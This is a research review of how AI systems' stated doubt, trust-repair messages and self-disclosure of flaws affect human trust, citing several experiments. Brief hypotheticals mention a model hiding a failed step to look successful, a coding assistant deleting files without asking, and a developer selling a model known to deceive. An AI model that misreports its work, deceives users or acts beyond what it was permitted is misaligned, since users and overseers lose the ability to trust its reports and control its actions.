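| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
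| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages in the list are multiples of four, as they would be if each came from only 25 judgements. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that.

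Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, examined whether such phrases also help people reach the right answer. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. They could use any resources, including the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with small changes, and chose the questions so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

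One group saw the answers without expressions of doubt. For a second group, half of the answers began with doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began impersonally, such as with "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers would begin with doubt, so wrong answers were no more likely to do so than right ones.

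| Outcome | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy, 1 to 5 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
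| Wish to use the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People in the "No AI" column never saw the AI's answers, so their 58.4% shows how often people would have reached the same answer on their own.

The phrase "I'm not sure" made people rely on the AI less and answer more accurately. Both effects were statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came from the questions the AI got wrong. People's belief in the AI's skill, honesty and goodwill hardly changed, but they were less willing to use it. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal" and so hard to trust. A company that judged the phrase by a customer survey could conclude that the phrase had failed, even though it helped people find the right answers.

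The impersonal wording had weaker effects, and people who saw it did not differ significantly on any measure from those who saw no expression of doubt. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters, but the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on reliance or accuracy. The clearest difference was in people's wish to use the AI, which only "I'm not sure" reduced.

Participants' explanations suggest why the wordings might work differently. Of those who read "I'm not sure", 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who read the impersonal version. Readers of the impersonal version more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. So the pronoun can affect whether people attribute the doubt to the AI's ability or to the difficulty of the task. A few participants suspected motives such as avoiding blame or appearing thoughtful.

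When the AI sometimes said "I'm not sure," people also seemed more careful with its other answers. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the "I'm not sure" group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw any doubt. The impersonal wording had no such effect. This comparison is also exploratory, but it suggests that a few admissions of doubt can work as a general warning.

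Even with the best wording, people did worse than those who had no AI. People who searched for themselves were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than the "I'm not sure" group, and much more often on the questions that the AI got wrong. When an AI is wrong half the time, almost anything that makes people rely on it less will help. Such wording needs a more careful test with an accurate AI, because it could lead people to reject correct answers.

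### Putting the doubt on the right answers

The results for the impersonal wording allow an estimate of what would happen with a better AI. When the AI was right, people answered correctly 94.8% of the time if it expressed no doubt and 83.1% if it expressed doubt. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 32.8% of the time without the doubt and 48.0% with it. Expressing doubt therefore led to about 12 fewer correct decisions per 100 right AI answers and about 15 more per 100 wrong ones.

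The table applies these rates to an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and to one that is right 90% of the time. It shows how many of 100 decisions people would get right.

| Answers that express doubt | AI right on 50 of 100 | AI right on 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 89 |
| Half of them, at random | 65 | 84 |
| All the wrong ones and no others | 71 | 90 |
| All the right ones and no others | 58 | 78 |

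Expressing doubt at random does no harm with the poor AI, but with the good one, people make about five fewer correct decisions per 100. At these rates, random doubt helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time. Expressing doubt about all the wrong answers and no others helps with either AI, although the gain is small when there are few errors to catch.

This is only a rough guide, because people would probably react differently to a better AI. If they learned that it was usually right to express doubt, they might check its uncertain answers more carefully and gain more than the table shows. But they might also stop checking its other answers, which would be dangerous if the AI sometimes made errors without expressing doubt.

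A developer has to know which answers are doubtful before it can usefully tell users about the doubt. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which language models' expressions of confidence and doubt were a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Newer models may do better, but adding "I'm not sure" to a model's answers doesn't by itself help users tell which ones are likely to be wrong.

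An AI system can tell users how uncertain it is without losing their trust, provided its stated confidence is accurate. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Radensky and colleagues, who varied how well a music recommendation system's stated confidence matched its performance. Accurate signals raised trust the most and did not encourage people to rely on the system too much, though some may still have relied on it too little. People may be less forgiving of uncertainty in a medical answer, because a wrong one can do more harm than a bad song recommendation.

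### Leaving out the doubtful parts

A developer that can identify doubtful statements could remove them instead of highlighting them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared these options in an experiment at IBM Research. The 148 participants each completed four tasks in which they read an AI's answer, such as a short biography, and then answered questions.

Do and Geyer illustrate the ways they presented doubtful information with the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", in which the move to Paris is doubtful. Some participants saw answers without any marking. Others saw the doubtful parts highlighted in orange, or the more reliable parts in blue. For another group, they replaced the doubtful parts with dots in square brackets. In the last version, they made those parts vaguer, so that the man moved "to another country in the 1950s".

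Participants trusted the AI more when the researchers removed the doubtful parts of its answers or made them vague than when the researchers highlighted those parts or left them unmarked. Participants did not rate the shortened or vaguer answers as lower in quality or less transparent, although both versions gave them less information about what the AI had originally written.

Participants' greater trust in the edited answers may have been well placed, so this result doesn't necessarily support hiding flaws. Human annotators had already identified the false statements, and the researchers checked and corrected the vague versions by hand, so the edited answers contained fewer errors. In a real product, software would have to find the false statements. It would miss some of them and remove some true ones, and readers might trust the edited answers more than they should.

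Highlighting lets readers look up the doubtful claims, but participants in an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Do and Geyer, wondered why an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. Yet Do and colleagues found in another experiment that people trusted answers more and could check them more easily when highlighting showed how reliable each part was than when the answers were in plain text. The results may differ because of the colours, the tasks or how the researchers chose the statements to highlight.

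The bracketed dots are a compromise between hiding a flaw and disclosing it. Before the experiment, Do and Geyer interviewed six people about possible designs, and most preferred this mark to removing text without marking the gap or inserting a longer explanation. One pointed out that the remaining text might not fit together, so readers should know that something was missing. The vague version doesn't show readers that anything is missing. Someone who reads that an architect moved abroad in the 1950s can't tell whether the AI omitted details because they were uncertain or to keep the text short.

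## Apologies, explanations and fixes after an AI failure

After people learn that an AI has failed, its developer can attempt trust repair, which is an apology, explanation, promise or fix meant to restore trust. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines the term more narrowly, as an act by an autonomous system in response to a violation that lowered trust. A chatbot's apology fits that definition, but a press release from its maker does not. Experiments on messages from a system tend to measure trust in the system, while experiments on company statements tend to measure the company's reputation.

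Suppose a program has labeled a malignant mole harmless. An apology expresses regret. An explanation gives a cause, such as too few photographs of dark skin in the training data. A denial rejects responsibility, perhaps by blaming the clinic's camera. A promise is a commitment that the program will do better next time, and an announced model update tells users that the developer has already changed the software behind the mistake.

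*When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026) reviews 62 studies and divides trust repair into four stages: the violation, the person's attempt to make sense of it, the violator's reaction, and the recalibrated trust that results. Recalibration is a stricter goal than recovery because trust has to match how reliable the system is. If an AI program still misreads moles on dark skin, patients with dark skin should not trust it as much as they did before, however good the apology.

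### Five responses to the same errors

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared four repair messages with no message. Their 300 online participants judged whether an AI had identified pictures correctly. Half of them saw shapes and half saw animals, and nobody told them the right answers. Some pictures were familiar, such as circles and cats, so people could easily catch the AI's mistakes. Others showed invented shapes or obscure animals such as the perentie, and people judged the AI correctly on these only about half the time, no better than guessing.

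The AI was a simulation, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes. It was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% again in the last ten. After each set, participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Before the last set, some read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or an announcement that the underlying model had changed. Each message also acknowledged that trust had fallen and expressed hope of regaining it. The groups were fairly small, with 30 people per message in each task.

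The bad phase lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. These drops are modest given that the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

The table shows how much each group's final trust differed from that of the group that read no message. The figures are derived from Pareek and colleagues' comparisons, which account for people's earlier trust.

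| Message before the last phase | Shape task | Animal task |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Without a message, the AI's return to 80% accuracy restored only part of the lost trust. After the update message, trust rose above its starting level. After a denial, trust stayed close to where it had been when the AI was mostly wrong.

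In both tasks, the update worked better than no message, a promise or a denial, and the differences were statistically significant. Pareek and colleagues also describe the apology as effective, but the only significant advantage they report for it is over denial. An apology may be better than no message, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons for the ranking. Many had seen the AI misidentify familiar things, so a denial looked like deception. Some saw the promise as a sign that the AI was learning, but one had assumed that the AI "was doing its best already". Some believed the AI's apology expressed regret, while others thought a machine couldn't feel any. The update implied that a faulty older model had caused the errors, which explained them and gave people a reason to expect different results.

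### Small effects and deliberate choices

Most research on trust repair by machines uses robots. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 such studies with 3,763 participants and compared each repair with no repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that they found a statistically significant but small overall effect, and that apologies and explanations did best. Esterwood calls the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

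The apology result from the picture experiment fits that conclusion. Trust scores had a standard deviation of about one point in the first two phases, so the apology's estimated advantage over no message was about 0.3 standard deviations. The announced update's advantage was about 0.7, which is large by comparison. But Pareek and colleagues introduced the update as a new strategy, and one experiment with a simulated AI is much weaker evidence than 22 studies, even though those studies used robots.

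The content of an apology seems to matter. *Trust repair in human-agent teams* used a task resembling a shooting game, in which a robotic teammate failed to detect an approaching enemy and then gave a message that included regret, an explanation, both or neither. Regret was crucial, and regret with an explanation repaired trust best. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, and favoured compensation. Compensation reduces what the user loses from a failure, so it can make depending on the robot less risky even if the robot doesn't improve.

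These failures were mostly lapses of skill. An AI that deceives a user raises doubts about its integrity, and an explanation may then help much less. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner led participants into a hazard and then explained why. It told some participants that it had failed to detect the threat, and others that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired perceptions of the partner's ability, integrity and benevolence, while explaining the choice repaired only perceptions of its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

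An honest explanation can therefore confirm people's suspicion that an AI is deceiving them. If a developer explains that its model hid a failed step because training had rewarded the appearance of success, users learn that the model can do the work but will also mislead them. Announcing an update might reassure them more. In the picture experiment, one participant who read about the update became less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. But that AI had only misidentified pictures, and the participant had seen no evidence of deceit.

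Repairs also work less well after repeated failures. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. Trust was hard to regain after multiple mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), in its summary of the field, reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring perceived ability and integrity as failures accumulate. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that had given a general apology.

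### When the company responds

After a serious failure, people usually hear from the company as well as its software. In *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, Choi (2024) asked 532 people in the United States to read about a fictional company, Hexxa, and rate its reputation from 1 to 7. They then read that a report had found Hexxa's AI recruiting tool biased in favour of men, and were shown one of nine statements from the company.

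In the denial, Hexxa insisted that it had built the tool for research and never used it to evaluate applicants. In the excuse, it admitted that the tool might be biased but blamed outside data. In the apology, it acknowledged the problem, stopped using the tool and said it would bring in outside experts to correct it. Choi also varied how much concern the company expressed for the people affected. The versions that expressed the most concern included a plan to spend $2 million on diversity and ethical responsibilities and to support university research on AI in recruitment.

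| Company's response | No language of concern | Language of concern | Concern and $2 million plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Excuse | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Apology | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.93 |

The figures are average reputation ratings after the statement. Before the scandal, the averages were between 4.0 and 4.2. When Hexxa apologised, expressed concern and announced the plan, its reputation therefore ended up much better than before the scandal. However, participants had read only a short company profile before the first rating, so their initial opinions were weak. A well-known company might gain less from a scandal.

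When the apology did not express concern, its advantage over denial was not significant (p = 0.15), even though it included stopping the tool. The two apologies that expressed concern were almost identical except that one added a plan involving $2 million and research, and that version was rated 1.11 points higher. Adding the plan to the excuse raised its rating by only 0.08 points, and the denial with the plan scored slightly lower than the denial without it. Promising money for a fix seems to impress people only if the company has accepted that something needs fixing.

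According to Choi's abstract, strong language of concern improved the results of all three responses, but the ratings after denial hardly moved. The experiment also cannot show the effect of regret alone, because every apology came with action on the tool. It had no group in which Hexxa stayed silent, so even denial might have been better than no answer. Hexxa was always responding to someone else's report rather than raising the problem first.

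A marketing experiment found a more favourable result for shifting the blame. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) studied "mirroring", in which a company attributes an AI's failure to misuse by the public. For example, a company might claim that hackers had typed instructions designed to make its chatbot misbehave.

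In the main study, 586 people in the United States read a news story about a fictional airline's failed chatbot. Different versions of the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or consumers. The airline then blamed consumers, with or without expressing empathy for them. When the airline's reply lacked empathy, its reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 if the news story had also blamed consumers and 3.46 if the story had blamed another party. When the reply expressed empathy, the averages were 4.28 and 4.29, respectively.

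Empathy raised the rating most, by 0.83 points, when the airline's account contradicted the news. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that mirroring with empathy can significantly reduce reputational damage. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that a company that blames its customers does better if it does so with empathy. Every participant read a denial of responsibility, so the experiment can't show whether blaming customers works better than an apology or silence.

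Choi's finding that expressing concern did almost nothing for a denial may not contradict this, because Hexxa denied having used the tool at all, whereas the airline accepted that its chatbot had failed and disputed only whose fault it was. The airline's response was closer to Hexxa's excuse, and adding concern to that excuse raised its rating by 0.70 points. Some of that rise may have occurred because the excuse without concern ended by calling the bias a small issue of the kind that "might happen from time to time", a sentence Choi left out of the other two versions.

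### Whether the restored trust is deserved

The airline experiment is the clearest case of a repair that reassured people without giving them a reason for more trust. Participants couldn't know whether customers had really misused the chatbot, and the empathetic sentence gave no information about whether it would fail again, yet their opinion of the company improved. Choi's participants had a better reason for trust, because a company that stops using a biased tool deserves more trust than one that keeps using it. But they had only Hexxa's promise to stop, and they rated the company minutes later.

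In the picture experiment, the AI did improve after the message, equally for everyone. People who read no message ended up trusting it less than at the start, although its accuracy had returned to the starting level. The update message may have corrected this excess caution, but it also raised trust above the starting level, and a rating from 1 to 7 can't show which level of trust was right. The researchers recorded how often people accepted the AI's answers, but they report the effects of the repairs only on the trust ratings, so it is unclear whether the message led to better decisions.

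Whether announcing a fix helps users depends on whether the fix is real, which they can't tell from the announcement alone. Suppose the announcement leads a user to accept 80 of an AI's next 100 answers instead of 50, choosing at random. If the AI is now right 80% of the time, an average of 24 of the 30 extra answers will be right. If the update changed nothing and the AI is still right only 20% of the time, the average will be 6.

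Users who can recognise errors can find out for themselves whether a fix has worked. One participant who had accepted the AI's apology lost trust in it again after it misidentified a cow. The same person would have had no such warning if the AI had misidentified a perentie, an Australian lizard that few people can recognise. Announcing a fix is therefore most likely to create undeserved trust where users can't check the answers, unless the developer also publishes test results from before and after the fix.

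A developer that discovers a flaw also has to choose whether to announce it at once or wait until it can announce a fix too. None of these experiments compared the two options. Hexxa's remedies always came with its first response, and the picture task's update always came after people had watched the AI do badly for ten trials. Someone who reads about a flaw and its fix together hasn't watched the AI do badly, so there may be little lost trust to restore.

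Announcing a flaw and its fix together tells users what caused the failure and how it was corrected, which may be why the update message worked so well. It also spares them a period of knowing about an uncorrected fault. But if the developer waits for the fix before disclosing the flaw, people keep relying on the faulty system. If it announces a fix before testing it properly, it risks the greater loss of trust that follows a broken promise. Telling users about the flaw immediately, and about the fix once tests have confirmed it, avoids both problems, but some people who read the first announcement may miss the second.

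## When an organisation reveals its own problem first

Hexxa and the airline, the fictional companies in the experiments above, were responding to bad news that someone else had published. An organisation can also announce its own failing first, which researchers call "stealing thunder". They call bad news "thunder" when it comes from an outsider. The terms come from trial law, where lawyers have long disagreed about whether to tell a jury the worst facts about their own client or leave that to the other side.

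### Confessing before a mock jury

*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested the tactic on students in two simulated trials. In the first, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of a criminal assault case. One version left out damaging evidence about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor brought it up. In the third, the defence lawyer mentioned it before the prosecutor did.

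Another 148 students heard a civil negligence case in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's main witness. Some students never heard this evidence, some heard it from the opposing lawyer, and some heard it from the witness himself. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less harm when it came from the side it hurt than when it came from the other side.

With three versions, researchers can make three comparisons.

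| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The other side reveals the evidence, or nobody does | The damage from being exposed |
| One's own side reveals it, or the other side does | The gain from speaking first |
| One's own side reveals it, or nobody does | The cost of confessing something that would have stayed hidden |

When researchers say that stealing thunder works, they mean the gain in the middle row. Many later experiments leave out the version without bad news, so they can't measure how much disclosing a problem hurts the discloser.

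The defendant in the assault trial did better when the defence lawyer raised the evidence than when only the prosecutor did. This happened even though jurors heard the evidence twice when the defence lawyer raised it, rather than once, and the repetition might have made it more memorable and so more harmful.

*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that a lawyer could reduce the harm from damaging evidence by revealing it before the opposing lawyer did. This worked even if the lawyer did not play the evidence down, and whether or not the opposing lawyer mentioned it too. It stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the other side had used this tactic on them, so the speaker's apparent motive matters.

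### From defendants to organisations

In a trial, it makes sense to compare disclosing a damaging fact with having it exposed, because the opposing lawyer's job is to reveal such facts. A company has no such opponent, and some of its secrets may never come out. The courtroom results therefore apply most directly to a company that expects a journalist or regulator to find the problem soon.

*The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication*, a doctoral dissertation (Claeys, 2012), reviews the early experiments on organisations. In 2003, Arpan and Pompper found that news reporters considered an organisation's spokespeople more credible if the organisation had broken the news of its own crisis. In 2005, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen similarly found that people rated an organisation as more credible if it had disclosed the crisis itself. Higher credibility was in turn associated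 with seeing the crisis as less severe.

Part of this gain may come from avoiding the penalty for seeming to hide something, since an organisation exposed by an outsider can be accused of dishonesty as well as the original failing. Claeys gives the example of a soldier who raped a doctoral student on a Belgian research ship. The Belgian armed forces did not tell the press, and when a newspaper found out, its story focused on the alleged cover-up instead of the crime.

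An outsider can also reveal a flaw that the company did not know about, as when a university laboratory finds a new way to make a chatbot give dangerous advice. If readers understand that the company hid nothing, they may penalise it less than the organisations in these experiments, and speaking first would have a smaller advantage. An experiment could test this by telling some readers that the company had known about the flaw and others that it had not.

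Self-disclosure may also change what else an organisation needs to say. *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* (Claeys and Cauberghe, 2012) varied both who broke the news and whether the organisation added a response, such as an apology, to the plain facts. The organisation needed to add a response when others broke the news, but the facts were enough when it broke the news itself. The large benefit of Hexxa's apology and $2 million plan may therefore not apply to a company that discloses its own problem first.

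The tactic has also worked for individual employees. In *Should I admit my wrongdoings?*, Guchait, Guzzo and colleagues (2023) asked hospitality managers to evaluate employees who had made mistakes. Employees who revealed their mistakes first got significantly better evaluations than those who did not, even when the researchers controlled for the severity of the mistake. Among those who spoke first, accepting responsibility led to better evaluations than blaming others.

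### Why speaking first helps

The most common explanation is that admitting a problem makes the organisation more credible. People expect an organisation in trouble to know mainly its own side and to tell only the parts that suit it. When it volunteers something damaging, they look for a reason, and an obvious one is that it is honest.

Two findings support this explanation. Williams and colleagues used path analysis, a statistical method that checks whether data fit a proposed chain of causes. Their results suggested that the confession raised credibility, which then affected the verdict. Claeys and Cauberghe also found that credibility accounted for the combined effect of timing and response on an organisation's reputation.

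However, path analysis can't prove the order of events. The researchers randomised who revealed the evidence, but they could not randomise how credible jurors found a lawyer. A juror who had already decided to acquit might have rated the defence as more credible for that reason.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Krylova and colleagues that people judged someone who confessed as more credible when an outsider had been unlikely to discover the wrongdoing. This fits the credibility explanation better than the others, because a confession the speaker could easily have avoided is better evidence of honesty than one made when exposure was imminent.

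Another explanation is that people find it odd for anyone to volunteer something truly damaging, so they conclude that the news can't be very serious. Dolnik and colleagues found that mock jurors considered the same evidence less incriminating when the defendant's own side revealed it.

Studies of organisations give less support to this explanation. According to Claeys, the reporters in Arpan and Pompper's study did not consider a crisis less severe when the organisation had disclosed it. Lee (2016) also found in *Weathering the crisis* that self-disclosure did not affect how severe participants thought the crisis was. The difference might arise because jurors have to decide what a piece of evidence implies about guilt, which leaves room for reinterpretation, while the harm in a company crisis is often plain from the report.

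The two explanations can both be true. In Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen's study, self-disclosure raised credibility, and people who found the organisation more credible saw the crisis as less severe. They may have believed its account of the damage.

Calibration depends on which explanation is right. Suppose a developer announces that its coding assistant sometimes deletes files without asking. Users who come to see the developer as more honest can still back up their files. Users who conclude that the problem must be minor, because the developer admitted it readily, may take fewer precautions than if they had read about it in a newspaper. A rise in trust after the announcement could come from either group.

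The last main explanation is that an early confession turns later coverage into old news. It draws on commodity theory, the idea that people value things, including information, more when they are hard to get. The same facts attract less interest when the organisation has already published them than when a journalist uncovers them.

*Is old news no news?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) found that participants paid less attention to later negative publicity when an organisation had disclosed its own crisis, and that this attention had less effect on their opinion of the organisation. In a further experiment, attention and its effect were both low after self-disclosure, regardless of how involved participants were in the crisis. Without self-disclosure, their involvement affected how much attention they paid.

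Reduced attention to later coverage can't be the whole explanation. Dolnik and colleagues found that stealing thunder also worked when the opposing lawyer never mentioned the evidence, so the jurors had no later coverage to ignore. But companies usually face further coverage, so reduced attention could matter more for them than for a defendant. It could also harm users if an outside researcher later shows that a flaw is worse than the developer announced, because people who already consider it old news may miss the correction.

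Another explanation, inoculation theory, has less support. It says an early confession works like a vaccine, by exposing people to a weak form of an attack so that they can resist a stronger one. The organisation would then have to refute the bad news as well as reveal it, but Claeys points out that self-disclosure works without any refutation.

The other idea is that speaking first lets an organisation frame the story its own way, as the American talk-show host David Letterman did when he told his audience about his affairs with staff as a funny anecdote. Dolnik and colleagues found no added benefit from framing evidence as unimportant. Claeys objects that the study changed what the speaker claimed about the evidence, not just how the speaker expressed it, so other kinds of framing might still help.

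### Saying why one confesses and how one found out

If a confession works because it suggests honesty, more detail might make it more effective. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar in which a more specific account of the wrongdoing improved the speaker's reputation and made the speaker seem more transparent and remorseful.

But an organisation that speaks first may not know the details yet and may have to correct its account later. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues therefore tested whether a speaker could gain by explaining the confession instead. They distinguish disclosure information, which gives the reason for confessing, from identification information, which describes how the speaker discovered the problem.

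In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician named Brian Wallace who campaigned against corruption, but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from a committee that oversees donations, and the rest from Wallace himself. He either stated only the facts or added an explanation. When he explained, he said he was confessing because he did not want to break the public's trust and because dishonesty was unjust, and that he and his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation. All the students read that he had returned the money.

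Students then rated him from 1 to 9 on questions about his trustworthiness (such as whether he was sincere), expertise (such as whether he was knowledgeable) and credibility (such as whether he was believable).

| How students learned of the donation | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the committee | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| From Wallace, facts only | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
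| From Wallace, with his reason for confessing | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| From Wallace, with how he found the problem | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| From Wallace, with both explanations | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

Speaking first raised Wallace's trustworthiness rating by about one point, and adding either explanation raised it by nearly another point. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one. With about 40 students per group, the gain from speaking first is a little over half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average student who heard the news from Wallace trusted him more than did about 70% of those who heard it from the committee. However, confessing without an explanation did not significantly raise his credibility (p = 0.16).

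Not all the students noticed who had revealed the donation. When asked whether Wallace had publicly admitted his behaviour, those who read the committee's version gave an average rating of 4.28 out of 9, while those who read his bare confession gave 6.00. The effect might have been larger if everyone had noticed. Outside an experiment, people may be even less likely to notice, because they often learn of a company's confession from a news report that focuses on the flaw.

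The researchers then combined this experiment with five others, for a total of 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. In some of them, the wrongdoer was a doctor who had not arranged proper checks, so his patient suffered complications after surgery. The combined results were clearer than those of the main experiment. A bare confession significantly improved all three ratings compared with exposure. Adding either explanation further improved trustworthiness and credibility but not expertise, although giving the reason for confessing had raised expertise in the main experiment.

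This pattern fits the distinction between integrity and ability. When a speaker explains a confession, people learn something about the speaker's honesty. Wallace's investigation might also have made him look competent, but on average it did not make him seem more expert. A developer that explains how it found a fault in its model may likewise seem more honest without seeming any better at building models. System cards already provide some of this explanation by describing the tests that revealed each problem.

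Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues write that giving the reason for confessing "roughly doubled" the benefit of stealing thunder for trustworthiness, because they report a correlation of 0.13 both for speaking first and for adding the reason. But their *t* values (the difference between two groups divided by its standard error) were 6.97 for speaking first and 3.61 for adding the reason. Since the groups were of broadly similar size, the reason probably added about half as much trust as speaking first did.

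The explanations were also flattering. The researchers acknowledge that a speaker would gain less by admitting that an employee had threatened to go public, or that someone had found the problem by luck. Their results support giving a reason for a confession that reflects well on the speaker, if there is a true one. A company that invented such a reason would also risk being found out.

In the combined data, putting things right had no detectable effect on the wrongdoer's trustworthiness. This is weak evidence against the strong effect of Hexxa's $2 million plan, because most of the six experiments either always mentioned a remedy or never did, so other differences between the experiments could have hidden its effect. Only one experiment varied the remedy separately from the message.

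### How far the evidence reaches

There appears to be no meta-analysis of self-disclosure experiments, and so no reliable average of their results across research groups. The nearest work covers crisis communication more broadly. *Reflections on a meta-analysis* comments on a meta-analysis of situational crisis communication theory, under which organisations should match their response to the type of crisis. *The relationship between crisis response strategies and behavioral intentions* (2024) reviews 33 studies of how an organisation's response affects what people intend to do.

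The six combined experiments are the best available substitute. They include all the data the team had collected on the question, even from experiments in which an explanation had no significant benefit, so selective publication can't account for the result. But the same group of researchers designed all six, every participant was a student, and the wrongdoer was always a man named Brian. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiments measured trust and not reliance.

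Earlier studies of stealing thunder had inconsistent results, and Kotowski wrote a thesis to explain why. Participants read about three situations in which someone revealed incriminating information while trying to persuade others. In some versions, the speaker also refuted the information. The results did not support Kotowski's hypotheses, so the inconsistency remained unexplained.

None of the self-disclosure experiments described here used an AI company. An AI developer's confession, unlike most of those in the experiments, often concerns a problem that will happen again. Wallace, for example, had already returned the money by the time students read about it. A developer that reports deception in a model it is still selling asks people to trust it while the problem continues. They may want to know why it released the model as well as why it confessed.

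## When revealing one's own problem does not help

Even if organisations benefit on average from being the first to reveal their own problems, doing so may not help in some cases. Researchers look for these cases by varying both who reveals the problem and another condition, such as the company's earlier reputation. If that condition changes the size of the effect, they call it a moderator.

When some other factor removes the benefit of self-disclosure, people judge an organisation that reveals its own problem no better or worse than one whose problem somebody else exposes.

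### A good or a bad name

*Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 65 students read a newspaper article about AescuMed, an invented company whose cholesterol drug could cause headaches. In the article, either AescuMed announced the side effect at a press conference or an outside agency revealed it. The students could then fill in a coupon for a free AescuMed health check on CD-ROM.

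Of those who read that AescuMed had disclosed the problem first, 59% (20 of 34) ordered the disc, compared with 13% (4 of 31) of those who read that the agency had. This result is valuable because most self-disclosure experiments record only ratings, not what people do. But a headache is a mild harm, ordering a free disc carries little risk, and with so few students the true gap could plausibly be from about 26 to 66 percentage points.

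The other two experiments also varied reputation. In one, 71 students read that a real paint and chemical manufacturer had spilled a large amount of waste into the Rhine. They learned this either from the company's chief executive or from an environmental group. Older headlines on the same web page described either successes, such as a prize for innovation, or troubles, such as shareholder protests and poor financial prospects.

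In the last experiment, 74 students read that an insurer had rejected almost all its customers' claims, including justified ones. Some read that the insurer had the most satisfied customers in the market and an award for excellence. Others read that it had the most dissatisfied customers and a regulator's warning for misconduct.

In both experiments, revealing the problem first made the company with the bad reputation seem more trustworthy but made no significant difference for the company with the good one. If the groups were equal in size, the published statistics for the chemical company imply that its trust rating rose by about half a point on a five-point scale when its reputation was bad, and hardly at all when it was good. Students in the insurance experiment wrote down their thoughts as they read, and one praised the company for having "the guts to reveal the problem itself".

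Fennis and Stroebe had predicted this pattern. People expect a company with a bad record to hide its problems, so they are surprised when it confesses, whereas exposure by someone else confirms their suspicion. They already expect honesty from a respected company, so they learn little when it confesses.

The researchers also suggest that the bad news did not damage the respected companies. Their experiments can't establish this, because nobody rated the companies beforehand and no group read a version without the bad news. The respected companies may have lost the same amount of trust whoever broke the news. With about 18 students in each group, the experiments could also have been too small to detect a modest gain from speaking first.

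*Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, seems to have found the opposite. Among organisations that disclosed their own crisis, those with a good reputation ended up more trusted than those with a bad one, and people were more willing to buy from them.

But both organisations in this comparison confessed, so it doesn't show which gained more by confessing. Suppose trust in a respected company is 5 whether it confesses or someone exposes it, while trust in a disreputable one is 4 after a confession and 3 after exposure. Only the disreputable company gains from confessing, yet the respected one is still trusted more after both confess. So the results of both experiments could be correct.

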